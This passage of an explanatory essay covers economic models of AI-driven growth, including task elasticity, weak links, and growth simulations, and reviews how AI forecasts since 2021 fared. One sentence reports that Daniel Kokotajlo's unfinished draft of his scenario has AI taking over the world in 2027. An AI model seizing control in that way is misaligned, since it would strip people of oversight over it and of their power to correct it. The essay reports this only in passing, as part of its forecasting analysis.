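| 0.3 | 8.8% more output | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 8.9% more | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.61 | 8.9% more | 19 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 9.0% more | 63 times | No limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 9.0% more | 90 times | No limit |

The elasticity hardly matters for a 10% improvement, which is why Acemoglu's simple multiplication works for small changes. For a hundredfold improvement, the elasticity changes the result by a factor of more than 30. If it is below 1, the unchanged tasks limit output no matter how good AI becomes at the others.

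Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, calls such tasks "weak links", since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but, as Jones notes, its user is not 100 million times as productive.

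Weak links also become expensive. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, the unchanged tasks rise from 10% to about 92% of spending. Businesses would then have a very strong reason to automate those tasks or find a way around them.

The example also assumes that workers stay in their current tasks. If they could move freely to the unchanged tasks, output would rise about 28 times instead of 9 at an elasticity of 0.5, and about 17 times instead of 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3. A forecaster who gets the elasticity right can still be far off if they misjudge how easily people change jobs.

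A ceiling on output does not limit how fast the economy grows before reaching it. An economy that becomes ten times larger in ten years grows by 26% a year, while one that takes fifty years grows by less than 5%. Economists who agree on the elasticity could therefore still disagree about whether growth will be explosive.

### Models in which machines join the labour force

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the substitute view mathematically. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially, and only people can do the rest. They set the elasticity at 0.5.

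In the "business-as-usual" scenario, there is no hardest task, so some tasks always remain for people even though machines take over about 1% of the remaining ones each year. The economy grows by about 2% a year. The two AGI scenarios assume that there is a hardest task, so machines eventually do everything. This happens after 20 years in one scenario and 5 years in the other, matching the range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

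Growth then speeds up in three steps. First, a new machine can do any job, so building one is equivalent to adding a worker. Second, output becomes roughly proportional to the number of machines, because the supply of people no longer limits it. Third, people invest part of the output in more machines, which produce more output to invest. Growth settles at

$$g=\frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta}=\frac{0.5-0.04-0.1}{2}=18\%$$

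Here $A$ is the yearly output from each unit of capital, $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future, $\delta$ is the rate at which machines wear out, and $\eta$ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. The 18% growth rate depends heavily on $A$. If $A$ were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%.

Wages collapse in both AGI scenarios, because a worker can earn no more than it costs to use a machine for the same job. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse there too, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

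If the model is extended so that machines also automate research, output can grow toward infinity within a finite time. If it is instead extended to include an essential input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, growth eventually stops even though automation continues. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) identifies the complexity of human tasks and the speed of AI progress as the critical assumptions. The model can be used to work out what follows if AI masters every task, but it provides no evidence that this will happen.

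*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) adds the process of building AI. Investment funds chips and research, which allow larger training runs. Larger runs automate more tasks, and spare computing power runs more copies of the models as "digital workers". These workers raise output, some of which pays for more chips. *GATE* uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61, so low output in some tasks still limits total output.

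Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can nonetheless exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. As a rough calculation, suppose digital workers become unlimited on 30% of tasks and people move to the rest. With an elasticity of 0.61, this is equivalent to having about 2.5 times as much labour, which raises total output by about 80% if capital stays the same. If that increase is spread over three years, output grows by about 22% a year. The tasks AI can't do limit the total gain, but growth is very high during those years because the gain arrives quickly.

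Potlogea and Ho also tested less favourable assumptions, in which investors were uncertain, developers expected less benefit from research and workers could not change tasks. Calculated growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

However, the default version gives growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. They can't fully explain the difference and take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as good a reason to doubt the model, which assumes that a single planner makes every investment decision and that physical tasks are no harder to automate than mental ones. On the other hand, *GATE* leaves out AI's effect on research in general, and including it would make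 growth faster.

### Why the acceleration could be slow

Jones and Tonetti use a lower elasticity, 0.3. They first ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks have a share $s$ of the economy, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinite software would make the country less than 1% richer. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work that can be done remotely on a computer makes up about a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by only 18%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead, the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

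Their account of the past supports the idea that improving the same few tasks isn't enough. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth in the American private sector would not have happened, even if machines had improved as fast as they did. But the estimate depends on data they got by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks people had automated in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the resulting rate of automation, machines' minimum lead over people in yearly productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

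They simulate a future economy in which AI helps produce both goods and new ideas, and workers can move between tasks. If machines keep improving as they have across the private sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

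An infinite income is of course impossible, so the second result mainly means that the model stops being useful at some point before 2060. The first result is less sceptical than it looks. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, and above 1 growth explodes. It is 0.95 in the slow simulation, which gives growth of 19% a year in the very long run. A rough version of their formula is

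$$\Phi\approx\frac{0.5+\frac{1.7}{1-\sigma}}{3}$$

where 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in people's own productivity, 1.7 is the percentage of remaining tasks automated each year and 3 is the starting growth rate. An elasticity of 0.3 gives just under 1, but 0.5 gives 1.3. A full recalculation would change other inputs too, but a modest change in the elasticity could evidently turn the slow case into an explosive one.

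The results have also changed between versions of the paper. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites 4% more output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that by July, the fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, because they expect automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes.

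Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that may need people for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia during the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the simulations.

Weak links may not delay harm the way they delay growth. Jones points out that damage to a single link can cause great harm, so an AI that is superhuman only at programming could help someone attack the financial system long before AI transforms the economy.

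### What evidence could fix the elasticity?

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly, so economists usually start from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite one review that favours 0.3 and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. *GATE* takes its value from a review with a range of 0.45 to 0.87.

These estimates probably overstate the elasticity between tasks. When machines become cheaper, businesses buy more of them, partly to do tasks that people used to do. Capital therefore replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another, and Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as an upper limit. This is a good argument for a value below the one in *GATE*, but it doesn't establish how far below.

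Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce a falling share, because people would then spend less in total on something as it became cheaper.

The size of the fall is harder to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.3. If computing output had grown a thousandfold relative to the economy while computers kept doing the same tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut their share of income by a factor of about ten million. Under the same assumptions, a fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply an elasticity of about 0.95. But computers have taken over many new tasks, which pushes their share up, so the true elasticity could be much lower than 0.95. The effect of new tasks can't be separated from the effect of the elasticity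 using the income share alone.

A better test would track spending on a fixed set of tasks as AI makes some of them cheap. AI companies would be a good place to try it, because agents have made coding much cheaper while experiments still need chips. Cotra's square-root rule for AI research is the formula above with equal weights and an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the pace of software progress. A few years of company records might therefore rule out one of the two values.

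Even a precise estimate of the elasticity might not hold as AI improves. *GATE* keeps the elasticity constant but acknowledges that the real relationship between human and AI work will probably change over time. AI could raise the elasticity by helping businesses redesign products so they no longer need a slow step, or lower it if the remaining tasks are ones that nothing else can replace.

Better AI also changes the weights, and this may matter more. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine and a person are perfect substitutes within any task the machine can do, even if one task is a poor substitute for another. A more general AI would therefore shrink the set of weak links without changing the elasticity. If the unchanged tasks in the worked example had 1% of the weight instead of 10%, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise 50-fold instead of 9-fold. Some of that last 1% might remain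 unautomated for legal or social reasons. Korinek and Suh mention judges and priests, whose work people may want humans to do even when a machine could.

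## The record of AI forecasts since 2021

Most economic forecasts about AI will take years to test, but forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and everyday use can often be checked within a year or two. By late 2026, enough of these shorter-term forecasts could be checked to compare how well different groups of forecasters had done.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts entered a tournament with 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions resolved so far. Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI progress that followed.

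| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A common way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

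$$B=(p-o)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025, so on that question the superforecasters scored $(0.023-1)^2\approx 0.95$ and the experts scored $(0.086-1)^2\approx 0.84$, both far worse than if they had said 50%.

Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters can expect their lowest score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 by saying 10%, 0.10 by saying 0% and 0.13 by saying 30%.

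A single bad score proves little, because an event with a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times. Suppose both groups had given their Olympiad probabilities to 40 separate events and only one had happened. The superforecasters would have had the better average score, 0.024 against the experts' 0.028, despite their larger miss on the event that happened. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. But the superforecasters underestimated all four AI results, which is harder to explain as bad luck.

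Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. They overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 10,000.

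### A history of the future

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is an imagined history of the years 2022 to 2026, written more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote each year on the assumption that his account of the previous years had come true. He later used much the same method for *AI 2027*.

He got the main technical steps right. In his forecast for 2025, developers focus less on making models bigger than on letting them run longer before answering, inside "bureaucracies" of cooperating parts that closely resemble today's agents and harnesses. In his forecast for 2026, AI assistants finally do useful paid work and investors are very excited, but world economic growth hasn't sped up.

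Kokotajlo got some details wrong. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would master the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that both happened in 2022. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024. He thought language models would become agents by training on games, but developers mostly used mathematics, coding and web research.

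His biggest miss was predicting that, by 2026, AI propaganda and censorship would have split the internet into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. He told Collier (2026), while reviewing the scenario for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had basically missed this. He suggested that technology companies had stopped trying so openly to steer political debate, but he also thought some of the effect might be real and hard to see.

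According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, his predictions about social effects were not even in the right direction overall. That is a little harsh. He was right about economic growth, and he underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

The published story stops at 2026, but Kokotajlo later disclosed that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft of the 2027 section. He thought many readers who expected such events to be more than 20 years away had found the story plausible without noticing what it was leading to. The forecasts that came true therefore cover years on which people with very different expectations could agree.

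### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 who took part were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
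| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The revenue question included an outdated starting figure, which explains only part of the forecast error. Tripling the correct figure would still have given just $19.2 billion.

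Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. Her forecasts were too high on most of the benchmarks and far too low on revenue. In January 2026, she published new forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, including a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. By March, she already considered this much too low and guessed more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November, the best models could do week-long test tasks, near the top of her January range but well short of her revised guess.

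She also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of August.

| Field | Easier task | Verdict | Harder task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new card game | Not done |
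| Logistics | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

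Cotra estimates that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, while logistics was roughly on schedule. She was sure that no AI had organised a whole wedding, because she would have heard about it.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found a similar pattern. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of the same forecasting panel, but the AI Digest's group had got the 2025 figure almost exactly right months earlier. He says he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the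 old trend and the new one.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, earlier than most forecasters had expected AI to solve a problem of this kind. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. In 2025, a panel of experts gave a 20% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*.

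Expert forecasts haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges their forecasts "just right" overall.

### Forecasts that were too high

Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

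Famous predictions have a much worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. The misses are Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's about code. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which probably drew attention partly because they were extreme, so these five are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

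Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that this had not happened by September. AI later wrote about 90% of Anthropic's own programming tool, so his forecast came true late and for a much narrower target. According to a reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, he also expected in 2023 that something very like AGI would arrive within two to three years. Kokotajlo, who is not a sceptic, told Collier that Amodei had been too bullish about this.

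Hinton now says his picture of radiology came from one former student who did nothing but read scans, according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026).

The record on driverless vehicles is thinner. *Thousand Authors*, a set of lecture slides on a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reports that truck driving was the only task whose expected date had moved noticeably later since the previous survey, which suggests the earlier date was too optimistic. Kokotajlo avoided that mistake in 2021 by writing that driverless cars were not coming soon. The 2025 expert panel expected driverless cars to provide 20% of rideshare trips by 2030, but it is too early to check that forecast.

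Forecasters on both sides are also too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question, about AI's rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer.

### Do errors on capability and effects point in opposite directions?

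Forecasts of AI capability since 2022 have mostly been too low, except for those made by some company leaders and those for a few benchmarks. Forecasts of revenue and use have also been too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July of that year. Most members of a forecasting panel expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

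The forecasts that were too high mostly concerned how institutions and the public would react, such as those of a divided internet, disappearing radiologists and a surge of public concern. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections on a large scale, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that this has not happened. Revenue can follow capability closely because buying a subscription takes a few minutes and needs nobody else's agreement, whereas a hospital or an electorate can respond in many more ways.

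In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, and asks where the economic growth and job losses are. This is a good question for anyone who predicted them by now. But Todd, Kokotajlo and most of the forecasters Todd reviewed had expected no large effects on growth or employment this early.

The sample is probably skewed, however, because people whose bold forecasts came true have more reason to publish a review than people whose forecasts did not.

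### Why experts still said 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, while company leaders were talking about AGI as if it were here or nearly here. Much of this gap comes from differences in what each group meant by AGI.

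To count as AGI under the panel's definition, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Falling short in a single occupation is therefore enough to delay the milestone. A system with capabilities as uneven as Greg Brockman of OpenAI predicted could easily fail this test.

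Panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. Their dates for AGI apply only if that happens. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would move the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance to between 2050 and 2065. The question also asks when other people will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when the system appears. Questions of this type are easy to misread. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct an earlier report because of one such question.

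The survey's panellists answered between April 20 and May 11, about four months before GPT-6 Astra and six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and METR published a result close to that before the survey closed. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, but Naam estimates that OpenAI's models passed eight hours within the year.

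Opinions can also change quickly, as the AI Futures Project's did in 2025 and 2026, so a survey from May is a poor guide to what the same experts would say in December.

These differences don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts, since some panellists surely expect slower progress than company leaders do. The panel's errors in forecasting time horizons suggest that its date of 2050 is too late, but they don't show by how much, because software tests cover only a small part of what the definition requires.

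### What a good record can show

Accurate forecasters have so far not shared a view of the future, so their record gives little reason to adopt one view over another. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

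People can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. A crucial difference between them is how strongly they think a high score indicates an ability to do real work. Benchmark forecasts can't settle that disagreement, no matter how many come true.

The number of correct forecasts can also overstate a forecaster's skill. A single cause, such as the success of reinforcement learning, raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, so a forecaster who foresaw it would be right many times because of one insight. Superforecasters' skill may also not extend to distant events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites research which found that they predicted events 300 days away as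 well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away, but the Olympiad question ran for about three years.

When asked how much his 2021 record should count in favour of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that the newer scenario covers fewer years but many more changes in technology. By April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of the 53 predictions it tracks as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind, while 22 had no clear result yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts on track, one clearly wrong and four still undecided.

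Cotra adds that she picked milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She therefore doesn't think their early arrival should automatically raise the probability she assigns to an intelligence explosion.

A forecast is a better test of a view when that view requires it and rival views don't. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting comes close to such a test, because it follows from their account of human ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver estimates that AI will take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen estimates one or two. The institute found in July 2026 that AI had matched superforecasters on its test questions. In September,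 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction hasn't failed yet, because matching people is not meaningfully outperforming them and one season's contest involves some luck. A clear and lasting AI lead in forecasting would count against it far more than another record score in mathematics.
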